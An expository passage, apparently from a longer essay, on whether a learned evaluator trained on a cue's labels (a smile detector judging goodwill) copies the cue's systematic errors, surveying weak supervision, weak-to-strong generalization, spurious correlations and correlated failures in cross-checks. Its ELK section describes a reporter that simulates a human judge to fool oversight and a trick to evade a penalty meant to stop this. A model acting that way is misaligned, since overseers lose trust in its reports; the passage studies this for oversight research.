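The result also depends on what the evaluator can observe. Suppose its input covers what people have done but not their faces. It cannot distinguish deadpan friends from other friends, or unfriendly people with posed smiles from other unfriendly people. The detector fires on 450 of the 500 friendly people, so *f* is 0.9 for all of them. It fires on 100 of the 500 unfriendly people, so *f* is 0.2 for all of them. With a threshold of one half, the evaluator now gets all 1,000 encounters right.

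The same 150 labels are still wrong, but nothing in this evaluator's input predicts which ones, so for this evaluator the errors are all random. Extra information can make random errors systematic. An evaluator that also received the lighting conditions might learn when shadows hide a smile, and would then copy some of the 30 errors corrected in the table.

A perfect score requires people's conduct to reveal their attitude completely, and real conduct doesn't. It also requires the wrong labels to be a minority within each group that the evaluator can distinguish. If more than half of the unfriendly people posed a smile, *f* would exceed one half for the whole group and the evaluator would trust all of them. People who learn that the agent rewards smiles could push *f* above one half.

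Most designers would give the evaluator more information than a record of conduct, and an agent that knows someone well usually knows whether that person is smiling.

### Small samples, easy features and familiar places

The derivation assumes unlimited data. When encounters are limited, the learner's inductive bias again determines which rule it adopts among those that fit about equally well. Suppose the agent works in a hotel and meets most of the smiling people it sees at the front desk. "At the front desk" then predicts the cue labels well. Given enough data, the learner would find that location adds little to the prediction once it knows who the person is and how they look. With a few hundred encounters, it may rely on location because that is easier to detect than a person's intentions.

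Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse how label errors affect this choice. They consider a linear classifier with enough inputs to fit every training label, even the wrong ones, by memorising irrelevant details of individual examples. Of the solutions that fit the data, standard training tends to find the one with the smallest weights. One of these solutions uses the real feature and memorises the mislabelled examples. Another uses a spurious correlate, which often needs smaller weights than the real feature, and memorises the correlate's exceptions as well.

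The choice depends on how many extra examples the spurious solution has to memorise. With *n* examples, a correlate that matches the true label in a share *γ* of them, and random label errors at a rate *r*, the extra number is

*n* × (1 − *γ*) × (1 − 2*r*).

With 1,000 examples and a correlate that is right 99% of the time, a learner that relies on the correlate must memorise 10 more examples than one that relies on the true feature if the labels are perfect, but only 5 more if a quarter of the labels are flipped. The learner will rely on the correlate if doing so needs smaller weights overall, even after memorising the extra examples. Random errors that do no lasting harm with unlimited data can therefore push a learner towards a shortcut when data are scarce. More data counteract this, because the number of exceptions to memorise grows with the number of examples.

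Qiao and Low also tested the effect on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. When they flipped 10% of the training labels at random, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4%, even though training gave each combination equal weight. When the training groups mixed the combinations, this accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6%.

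Part of that fall may be the damage wrong labels do to any small group. Algorithms designed to avoid spurious correlates had no consistent advantage on the real photographs, though some had also resisted label errors in a synthetic test. Qiao and Low suggest that the problem may be milder in practice than in their theory, partly because a model that already has good general features needs less training and memorises less.

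A shortcut such as the front desk is less dangerous to a cross-check than an inherited blind spot. An evaluator that relies on the shortcut will rate a scowling stranger at the desk as trustworthy, but the smile detector won't fire, so their outputs will differ. The shortcut adds joint failures only when a hostile person is both at the desk and smiling, as a dishonest receptionist would be.

### Choosing a direction or a threshold by its fit to the cue

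An evaluator can inherit a cue's errors even if it isn't trained on the cue's labels. Suppose the agent has already learned its representations without labels, and goodwill corresponds to a *direction* in them, a particular weighted sum of internal activity. To find that direction, the designer tests candidates and picks the one that best matches the smile detector. The detector's errors can't damage the representations, but they can affect which direction the designer picks.

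Suppose that, in the 1,000 encounters, one direction tracks goodwill perfectly and another tracks whether the person is smiling. The goodwill direction matches the detector in 850 cases. The smiling direction matches it in 970, because it differs only on the 30 random errors. A designer who keeps the direction with the better fit discards a perfect evaluator in favour of one that makes 120 errors. More labels make this choice more certain, because the two directions differ only in the conflict cases, where the detector always matches the smiling direction. In a random sample of 20 encounters, there is about an 8% chance that no conflict case appears and the two directions tie; otherwise, the smiling direction fits better.

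Even if the learner finds the right direction, a threshold fitted to the cue labels can be too low, for the same reason that polite smiles push a calibration curve too high. The learner then classifies anyone who is at least polite to me as meaning me well.

A good fit can be misleading even when the labels are correct. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained *linear probes* on the image classifier ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in a network's internal activity. Each probe learned from 50 images that contained its object and 50 that didn't. ResNet50 has so many internal values that every probe fitted its training images perfectly, so training accuracy couldn't distinguish good probes from bad ones.

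They then trained a second, deliberately wrong probe for each object. For "horse", they collected 50 images without a horse that the first probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained the second probe to accept them without ever showing it a horse. On new images, these second probes identified the intended objects with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.44 for sinks and toilets. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that "building" probes often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because these show whether there is sky.

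Some of the similarity follows from the method, since the first probe selected the examples for the second. The ordinary probes had also learned something real, because moving the network's activity along the "dog" direction raised its scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time expected for an irrelevant direction. But a probe scored 74% without any example of the object, so agreement with labels is weak evidence that a probe has found the right concept. The goodwill designer's problem is harder because the cue labels actively favour the wrong direction.

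### Obesity as a label for diabetes

Machine-learning researchers have long trained models on labels from imperfect rules. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. Users write *labelling functions*, such as keyword rules, that each label some of the data and leave the rest unlabelled. They then combine the labels and train a final model on them. A smile detector that supplies goodwill labels is a labelling function in this sense.

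In *Adversarial Label Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2018) give the example of physicians who know that obesity can indicate diabetes and how often that indicator is wrong. They argue that a model trained on the indicator will learn to detect obesity instead of diabetes. Such a model would miss thin diabetics. Knowing the error rate doesn't solve the problem, because the rate doesn't show which patients are mislabeled. Adding high blood pressure as a second indicator may not help much, since it is correlated with obesity and a learning method can treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

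Arachie and Huang ran no experiment on the diabetes example, but their baseline results test the idea on 11 two-class tasks, ranging from clothing images to credit risk. For each task, they built a weak rule from a single feature, then trained a student with access to all the features, using only the rule's answers as labels. On every task, the student's accuracy was within two percentage points of the rule's, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

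In the most striking case, the task was to tell dresses from sneakers. The rule used the brightness of one pixel and was right 50.8% of the time. The student had the whole image and was right 50.6% of the time. The paper's proposed method reached 99.8% from the same rule and its error rate, so the images contained enough information to do better. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the rule and the student made the same mistakes. But the student's input included the rule's only feature, so it could copy the rule exactly, and the derivation predicts that it would.

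### Text classifiers that learn the labelling rule

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, separated the amount of label error from its kind. They studied a rule that labels a document by its *seed words*, so that a review containing "happy" counts as positive. In their examples, the rule labels a post about optional car features as "Computer" because it mentions power windows, and a report on a judge's order about an abortion protest as "Science" because it calls him a circuit judge. Across six datasets, 11% to 32% of the rule's labels were wrong.

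For comparison, they flipped some of the true labels at random, matching the overall error rate, the error rate in each class and how often each class was mislabeled as each other class. The two sets therefore differed only in whether the text predicted the errors. They trained the same kind of classifier on each set and ranked the training labels by the classifier's confidence in them, to see whether the wrong labels would rank lowest.

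When labels were flipped at random, the wrong ones fell toward the bottom of the classifier's confidence ranking. With the seed-word rule, many wrong labels stayed near the top, because the classifier had learned that the seed word implies the label. Deleting the seed words from the training text largely fixed this, which supports the explanation. On a collection of newsgroup posts, training on all the rule's labels gave 80.1% accuracy, while training on only the correct ones gave 90.6%.

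The goodwill example shows why the ranking fails. The evaluator gives an ordinary friend a 98% probability of setting off the detector, so it assigns a low probability to the 30 random errors, where the smile label is missing. It assigns a probability of 1 to the labels on the 120 conflict cases. A designer who cleaned the data by discarding improbable labels would remove the 30 errors that the evaluator can already correct and keep all the other errors.

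Of the experiments covered here, this one is probably the closest to training on a smile detector, because its fixed rule responds to a surface pattern that the learner can also detect. But the task was sorting texts by topic or sentiment, and nobody was choosing words to exploit the rule. Dong and colleagues note a resemblance to *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker adds a trigger word to some training texts and changes their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's label whenever the word appears. A posed smile could work as the same kind of trigger, except that the designer's own labels would have created it.

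### Labels written by language models

Developers now often use a large language model to label data for a smaller one. The large model is far less crude than a keyword rule or a smile detector, but its errors can still be systematic. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of work on harmful content, reports that these models' labelling biases run in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. The models often overreact to sensitive terms, much like the seed-word problem. The review warns that abuse detectors trained on flawed explanations from these models can inherit the models' bias.

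Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this passing on of bias *bias inheritance* in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They trained language models on real data mixed in varying proportions with data generated by a language model. The inherited bias reduced performance on classification and writing tasks directly related to it. How well their three remedies worked depended on the task and the type of bias.

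In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) used two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to label texts for a smaller "student" classifier. They divide the student's expected error approximately into the difference between the language model's labels and the true ones, and the student's failure to match the language model. More training data can shrink only the failure to match, so the student's accuracy levels off below what correct labels would allow.

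The loss in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On film reviews, students trained on the smaller model's labels reached 93.3%, almost matching the 93.8% reached with correct labels. On product descriptions they reached 66.1%, against 92.7% with the larger model's labels and 96.3% with correct ones. But on a set of tweets containing hate speech and offensive language, the larger model's labels produced a less accurate student than the smaller model's did, at 83.9% against 86.9%.

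The labeller's uncertainty was again a poor guide to which errors were harmful. When Lu and Smith replaced the labels the larger model was least certain about with correct ones, accuracy on product descriptions was 91.8%, slightly lower than without the replacements. This would be expected if the damage came mainly from wrong labels that the model was confident about.

Lu and Smith accept that better language models may make the problem less important, and both of their labellers are now old. A better labeller leaves fewer errors to copy, but the derivation applies to whatever systematic errors remain. Lu and Smith's figures mostly measure overall accuracy, whereas a cross-check depends on how often the labeller and the student are wrong about the same item. The closest evidence on shared errors is their manual check, in which both the language model and its student did consistently worse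 on the rarer classes.

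## When a stronger learner corrects its teacher

By the time the goodwill agent starts learning from its smile detector, it may already have an internal pattern that is active when somebody means well. If so, the smile labels only have to indicate that this is the pattern the designer has in mind, rather than teach the agent what goodwill is. Labels that are right 85% of the time might be good enough for that.

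The main reply to the argument that a learner copies its teacher's systematic errors is that a stronger learner may correct them. The argument assumed unlimited data and a learner that can fit any pattern. If the data are limited and goodwill is easier to learn than the smile detector's mistakes, the learner may learn goodwill without the mistakes.

### Training GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model

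Experiments with language models show something like this. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained capable models on labels from weaker ones and found that the students usually became more accurate than their teachers, a result they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

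Each experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers took a small model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained it further on correct labels for one task. Its predictions on new examples became the weak labels.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling, meaning how well it could do the task with good supervision.

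They summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging for the goodwill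 agent, because only the third task trains a model to be a learned value signal.

Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the term reinforces whatever the student already tends to predict, so an evaluator that already relied on smiles would probably become more confident in them.

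The language models' training text came from people and probably included tasks very similar to many of the test tasks, an advantage the goodwill agent might lack. To check whether the effect depends on this, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label photographs for students built on DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels. Like DINO, the goodwill agent has to form its concepts before anyone labels them, so this smaller experiment may be a better guide to it.

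Even the successful students copied some mistakes. Without the confidence term, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the two share some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap, which matches the derivation for the smile detector.

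Training on weak labels can improve a student's representations even when the student's answers are poor. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the researchers trained the model on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. A designer with some independent labels might therefore train the agent's representations on the smile detector's labels, then use the independent labels to choose the direction that the evaluator reads.

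### Why a student may be unable to copy a mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain mathematically when a student corrects its teacher. They call this *pseudolabel correction*, where a pseudolabel is a label that comes from a rule or a model and may be wrong. In their example, a rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves other reviews unlabelled.

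A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. It then fits every label, so it repeats all of the rule's mistakes.

A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences may be less likely to copy the rule's mistakes. Suppose an angry review calls a film an incredible waste of money, and the rule labels it positive because of the word "incredible". A close paraphrase calls the film a horrible waste of money, and the rule correctly labels it negative. If the student represents the two reviews almost identically, it will give both the same answer, so it can't copy the wrong label on the first without contradicting the right label on the second. If each mislabelled review has enough correctly labelled close paraphrases, the student fits the labels best by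 classifying the mislabelled reviews correctly.

Lang and colleagues measure how well the two kinds of review connect with a number *c*. Consider all the correctly labelled reviews in one class, say the negative ones, and suppose that the student is right about a share *u* of them. The neighbours of those reviews must then include more than *c* × *u* of the wrongly labelled reviews in the class. A student that always gives neighbours the same answer will be right about those too. For such a student, provided that it fits the labels reasonably well and *u* isn't too small, the theorem gives

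true error ≤ disagreement with the rule + *α* × (1 − 1.5*c*),

where *α* is the rule's error rate in the class. If nothing connected the two kinds of review, *c* would be zero and the bound would be the disagreement plus *α*, which can never be better than the rule. The bound guarantees an improvement on the rule when the disagreement is below 1.5 × *c* × *α*. The full theorem adds a penalty for cases where the student treats neighbours differently, and a further version requires only that it treats most neighbours alike.

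Lang and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews, using a student that read sentence representations from a pretrained model. Among the reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on about 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones. The researchers estimated *c* with computer-generated paraphrases and got about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. In the worst of five training runs, the student's error was 4% on negative reviews but 35% on positive ones, slightly worse than the rule. The theory's error bounds, 5% and 37%, show a similar gap. The researchers call their method of estimating *c* a heuristic and their experiments limited in scope.

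Like the goodwill evaluator, this student learned from a fixed rule about surface features. Its representation and training were the same for both classes, yet it corrected most of the rule's errors in one class and made no net correction in the other. So even if a rich representation has corrected a smile detector's false negatives, a designer can't assume it will also correct the false positives.

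Whether the evaluator corrects the smiling con man's wrong label depends on which people the agent's representation places near him. If the representation emphasises conduct, his neighbours are mostly con men who aren't smiling. The evaluator then fits the labels better by rating him untrustworthy, as the evaluator given only conduct did in the thousand encounters. If the representation emphasises faces, his neighbours are smiling friends, and the evaluator can reproduce his wrong label without fitting the other labels less well. Its tendency to rate neighbours alike then reinforces the error, because it extends the friends' correct labels to him.

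### When the learner models its labeller

An earlier argument about AI oversight leads to a more pessimistic prediction. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. To predict such a video, the AI must have some internal representation of the tampering. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from people who watched the videos.

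Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts what the AI knows about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers when the video would fool a person. If the training data contain no such cases, and the human answers are all correct, both fit the data equally well. If those answers contain any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

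The researchers mostly set human mistakes aside because they think the problem is hard enough without them. A designer who uses smile labels can't set mistakes aside, because 15% of the labels in the running example are wrong. The smile detector is also much easier to simulate than a person. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about a video, which may take more computation than translating what the AI already knows. To simulate the smile detector, the evaluator only needs the belief "he is smiling", which the agent probably has anyway.

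It is hard to steer a learner away from simulating a person when simulation is this simple and fast. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state, because a human simulator needs only the video. But, as Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes, a reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the internal state but still don't convey what the AI knows. If simulating the person is much simpler and faster than translating, then this trick is also much simpler and faster than translating.

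These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible learner for which it fails, and they don't estimate how common such learners are. Some evidence from language models points the other way. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. They doubt this will always hold. Their students had no particular reason to represent how a small language model goes wrong, but future models will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, just as an agent that lives among people will have learned a lot about smiles.

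### How quickly the labels can overcome a good start

The reply to the pessimistic argument depends on the learner's initial preference for the intended concept. A simple calculation shows how quickly cue labels can weaken that preference once the learner also considers the labelling process.

Suppose the learner has two explanations for its labels. The goodwill explanation is that the labels record who means well, with random errors 15% of the time. The smile explanation is that they record who is smiling, with random errors 3% of the time. These error rates are the ones in the thousand encounters. Suppose also that the learner starts out favoring the goodwill explanation at odds of a million to one.

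In a conflict case, the label matches the smile. The smile explanation gives this label a probability of 0.97 and the goodwill explanation gives it 0.15, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of smiles by about 6.5. In an ordinary encounter, both explanations predict the label, but with probabilities of 0.97 for smiles and 0.85 for goodwill, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.14. When the detector makes a random error, the odds in favour of smiles fall by a factor of 5. The example has 12% conflict cases, 85% ordinary encounters and 3% random errors, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.33 per encounter on average. At that rate, the million-to-one preference for goodwill is gone after about 48 encounters.

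The learner can keep its preference for longer if it can't represent the smile explanation accurately. This may partly explain why large language models don't simply imitate small ones. A learner with more hypotheses than its teacher may still have none that matches the teacher's output. Suppose a weak model picks one of two rules at random each time it labels an example. A learner that can represent both rules might still have no hypothesis that fits the mixture, and may settle on the better rule. But a smile detector applies the same rule every time, and a capable agent is likely to have a hypothesis that fits it.

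A designer could also limit how much the cue labels count in total. If all of them together could shift the odds by at most a factor of a thousand, the goodwill explanation would keep odds of at least a thousand to one. Giving every label a smaller but fixed weight would only delay the outcome, because enough labels would still add up. However, if the learner started with the wrong preference, a limit on the total would also restrict how far correct labels could shift it.

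### How easy the errors are to imitate

Whether the student corrects its teacher therefore depends mainly on how easily it can fit the teacher's errors compared with the intended concept, and on how long it trains. Burns and colleagues tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same.

In one experiment, researchers used a mid-sized model's internal activity as it processed science questions. The supervisors were linear probes that used only some of the available features. The student was a probe that used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy.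 Trained on these labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

The first arrangement resembles one in which an agent that sees both faces and conduct learns from a detector that sees only faces. But the supervisors had learned the task from correct labels, so their features were probably more relevant to the task than a smile is to goodwill. The extra features still didn't help the student much.

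In another test, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the weak supervisor's answer. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, though this varied widely between tasks. The models started with the same ability to do the tasks as before, but copying the supervisor had become easier than working out the answers.

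An agent that believes "he is smiling" whenever the smile detector fires is in almost the same position, so this is strong evidence against relying on a capable evaluator to correct its teacher. The difference is that the agent would have to discover that smiles predict the labels, whereas the added sentence stated the label outright. But it wouldn't need many encounters to discover this, because smiles predict 97% of the labels in the running example.

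### Cows, camels and the mix of training cases

In all these experiments, the teacher and student learned from similar collections of examples. A designer might instead train the goodwill evaluator on a collection where polite hostility is more or less common than in the one used to tune the smile detector. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse how such a difference affects the student in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

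They use the familiar example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. Photographs that break this pattern are the minority group. In the mathematical model, each example has two kinds of feature:

- The *core features* determine the correct answer, as the animal itself does. There are many of them, and their relation to the answer is the same in both groups.
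- The *group features* show whether the example belongs to the majority or the minority, as an unusual background does. There are only a few of them.

The task is to predict a number, and the weak teacher learns from labels that contain random noise. Both models' representations include the core features, along with combinations of core and group features. The teacher's representation mixes in more group features than the strong student's, so the teacher has to estimate more irrelevant quantities from the same data.

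The minority share can differ between datasets. Let it be *t* in the teacher's training data, *s* in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and *e* in the test data. With *e* = 0.5, the test counts both groups equally. For large datasets, Liu and colleagues show that the teacher's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

*A* × (*p* + (*e* − *t*)² × |*μ*|² / *σ*²).

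The factor *A* is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features, divided by the number of the teacher's training examples. The number *p* is one more than the number of group features in the teacher's representation. The vector *μ* is the difference between the two groups' average group features, as the teacher represents them, and *σ*² is the variance of those features within a group. The ratio |*μ*|²/*σ*² measures how clearly the groups are separated.

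The student's error approaches

*A* × (*k* + |(*s* − *t*)*μ* + (*e* − *s*)*ν*|² / *σ*²),

plus a term that becomes negligible when the student has plenty of teacher-labelled examples. Here *k* is at least 1 and increases with the overlap between the two models' group features. The vector *ν* is the part of the student's own group difference that overlaps with the teacher's features. In each formula, the first term in the brackets comes from noise and the second from the mix of groups.

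If the teacher's and student's data have the same minority share, the student does better than the teacher once it has enough examples. The student averages out some of the teacher's noise and can also be less sensitive to the groups. The gain is larger when the two models represent the groups differently. This fits the explanation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) that students gain when their knowledge complements the teacher's.

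The formulas are easiest to compare when the two models share no group features, so that *k* = 1 and *ν* = 0. If *D* = |*μ*|²/*σ*², then without the factor *A*, the teacher's error is *p* + (*e* − *t*)²*D* and the student's is 1 + (*s* − *t*)²*D*. The student has less noise, but its error grows with the difference between its own data and the teacher's.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, 40% of the teacher's data come from the minority group, but only 10% of the student's do. On a test that counts the groups equally, the teacher's error is *p* + 0.01*D* and the student's is 1 + 0.09*D*. The student does worse than its teacher if *D* exceeds 12.5 × (*p* − 1), however many teacher-labelled examples it has. With *p* = 2 and *D* = 20, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. If the student's data were also 40% minority, its error would fall to 1.

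The penalty arises because a regression is most accurate near the average of its training data. A student that shares no group features with its teacher can't reproduce how the teacher's answers vary between groups, so it learns an average of those answers over its own examples. If those examples have a different mix of groups from the teacher's training data, that average relies on the teacher where its estimates are less accurate.

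### Why balanced data can make the student worse

Liu and colleagues then tested the theory on image classification. They used four datasets in which a background or personal characteristic is a spurious correlate of the label:

| Dataset | What the models classify | Spurious correlate | Minority share in the original training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water birds and land birds | background | 5% |
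| BFFHQ | faces | age or gender, which go together | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | objects | background | 0% |
| BG-COCO, which they made themselves | cats and dogs | indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

They drew teachers and students from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer of each. In one set of tests, the teacher learned from balanced data, and the student's advantage over it grew as the minority share in the student's data rose towards one half. Most designers would expect this, because balanced data make the spurious correlate less useful.

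In the other set, the teacher learned from the original, unbalanced data. When the student's data had the same imbalance, the student did better than its teacher on all four datasets. But the advantage shrank as the researchers balanced the student's data, both in average accuracy and in accuracy on the worst group, which they measured on three of the datasets.

A biased teacher is less reliable on minority examples, so adding more of these examples to the student's data probably adds more wrong labels. The goodwill designer could easily make this mistake after noticing that hostile people who smile are rare in the training data. If the designer adds more encounters with such people and the smile detector labels them, almost every one will teach the evaluator that a hostile smile means goodwill. The extra conflict cases would help only if the labels came from a source other than the smile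 detector.

### Retraining on the cases where the student is confident

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for students whose data have a different mix of groups from the teacher's. After ordinary training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident, with the teacher's labels, and train the student again on those. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority.

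For the second round, they replace log loss with *generalized cross-entropy*. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability *P*, this loss is (1 − *P*^*q*)/*q*, where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes log loss. Larger values reduce the penalty for confidently disagreeing with the teacher, so training pushes the student less to change its answer in those cases. At *P* = 0.01, log loss is 4.6, while the generalized loss with *q* = 0.7 is about 1.4.

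Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across datasets, pairs of models and the two kinds of mismatch. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and was 21.1% on the worst group in Waterbirds. The three failures occurred when the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced. Of the combinations tested, this is the most like a designer collecting extra conflict cases for a smile detector to label.

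In that combination, the method works partly by discarding minority examples, which restores some of the imbalance that the student shares with its teacher. Selecting examples also mattered more there than changing the loss. On the worst group in Waterbirds, retraining on all the data instead of the selected part lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while returning to ordinary log loss lowered it by 2.4.

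Selecting by confidence can help only if the student is less confident about the cases its teacher gets wrong. This was apparently true of many of the minority photographs, but it was not true of the posed smiles in the thousand encounters or of many mislabelled texts in the seed-word experiments. With a smile detector as the teacher, the same method could therefore keep the posed smiles and discard some of the ordinary encounters. A designer would need at least a few independently labelled conflict cases to find out whether the selection removes the teacher's errors or keeps them.

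### What a more accurate student may still get wrong

Liu, Dong and Lei's theory leaves out the smile detector's main weakness. Both of their models can represent the true function exactly because both can read the core features. The teacher's errors are *estimation errors*, which come from learning with limited and noisy data, so with unlimited correct labels it would make no avoidable errors. Doubling the teacher's training set halves the factor *A*, which halves both the teacher's error and the main part of the student's.

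A smile detector also has an *approximation error*, because no rule about mouth shapes can capture whether somebody means well. More training data wouldn't remove this error, and the formulas contain no term for it. The guarantee that a student with a matching mix of cases will outperform its teacher therefore doesn't carry over to cue labels. Much of the evidence from language models has a similar limitation, because the weak supervisors in the main experiments had learned the real task from correct labels, whereas nobody trained the smile detector to recognise goodwill.

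A gain in accuracy also doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the student shares with its teacher. In the thousand encounters, the evaluator that sees faces raises accuracy from 85% to 88%. A perfect evaluator would score 100%, so the performance gap recovered is 3/15, or 20%. This would count as weak-to-strong generalization, but an alarm triggered by disagreement between the evaluator and its teacher would still miss all 120 of the evaluator's mistakes.

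A different evaluator could also be right 88% of the time but make its 120 mistakes on encounters that the smile detector gets right. It would recover the same 20% of the gap. The evaluator and the smile detector would disagree whenever either was wrong, so the alarm would flag all 270 errors.

How often the student and teacher agree gives some indication of which situation a designer is in. They can't both be right more often than the teacher is, so any agreement beyond the teacher's accuracy must be shared errors. The evaluator that sees faces agrees with the smile detector 97% of the time, and the detector is right 85% of the time, so they share errors on at least 12% of encounters. Lower agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, because an evaluator that makes many mistakes of its own will agree with the detector less often and may still trust every posed smile.

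## What shared errors do to the cross-check

A cross-check can only catch a mistake if at least one of the detectors is right, so its value depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. Let *a* be the smile detector's error rate and *b* the concept evaluator's. If the errors are independent, both detectors are wrong in a share *ab* of cases. More generally,

P(both wrong) = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

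where *r* is the correlation between their errors. This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the covariance is P(both wrong) − *ab*, and the square root is the product of the two standard deviations.

Accurate detectors agree most of the time because both track the truth. A cross-check requires *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the true state, one detector's output doesn't help us predict the other's. A designer therefore has to apply the formula separately to friendly and unfriendly people.

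In the thousand encounters, 500 people are unfriendly. The smile detector approves 100 of them and the evaluator that sees faces approves 80, so *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.16. Independent detectors with these error rates would both approve 3.2% of unfriendly people, or 16. These two both approve all 80 people who pose a smile, so *r* is about 0.87. It can't be higher with these error rates, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the evaluator is wrong.

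A much weaker correlation can also make the cross-check much less reliable if errors are rare. Two independent detectors that are each wrong 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of *r* = 0.1, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. If both detectors have error rate *a*, each misses a share *a* + *r*(1 − *a*) of the other's errors, which never falls below *r* however accurate the detectors become.

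### Requiring agreement and raising an alarm

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an Airbus A310 control system that runs two separately written programs and disconnects if their outputs differ too much for too long. Backup procedures then let the crew keep flying and land. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the lights red. Other engineers proposed to save on testing by running two programs on many cases and assuming that the output was correct wherever they agreed. The A310 system relies on its programs disagreeing when one fails, whereas the testing proposal treats agreement as evidence that both are right.

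For the goodwill agent, the table compares the trained pair with an imaginary pair that has the same error rates but independent errors.

| Result in 1,000 encounters | Independent pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly people whom both approve | 16 | 80 |
| Friendly people whom at least one rejects | 86 | 50 |
| Total errors if the agent requires agreement | 102 | 130 |
| Disagreements that raise an alarm | 230 | 30 |
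| Evaluator's errors that raise an alarm | 100 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

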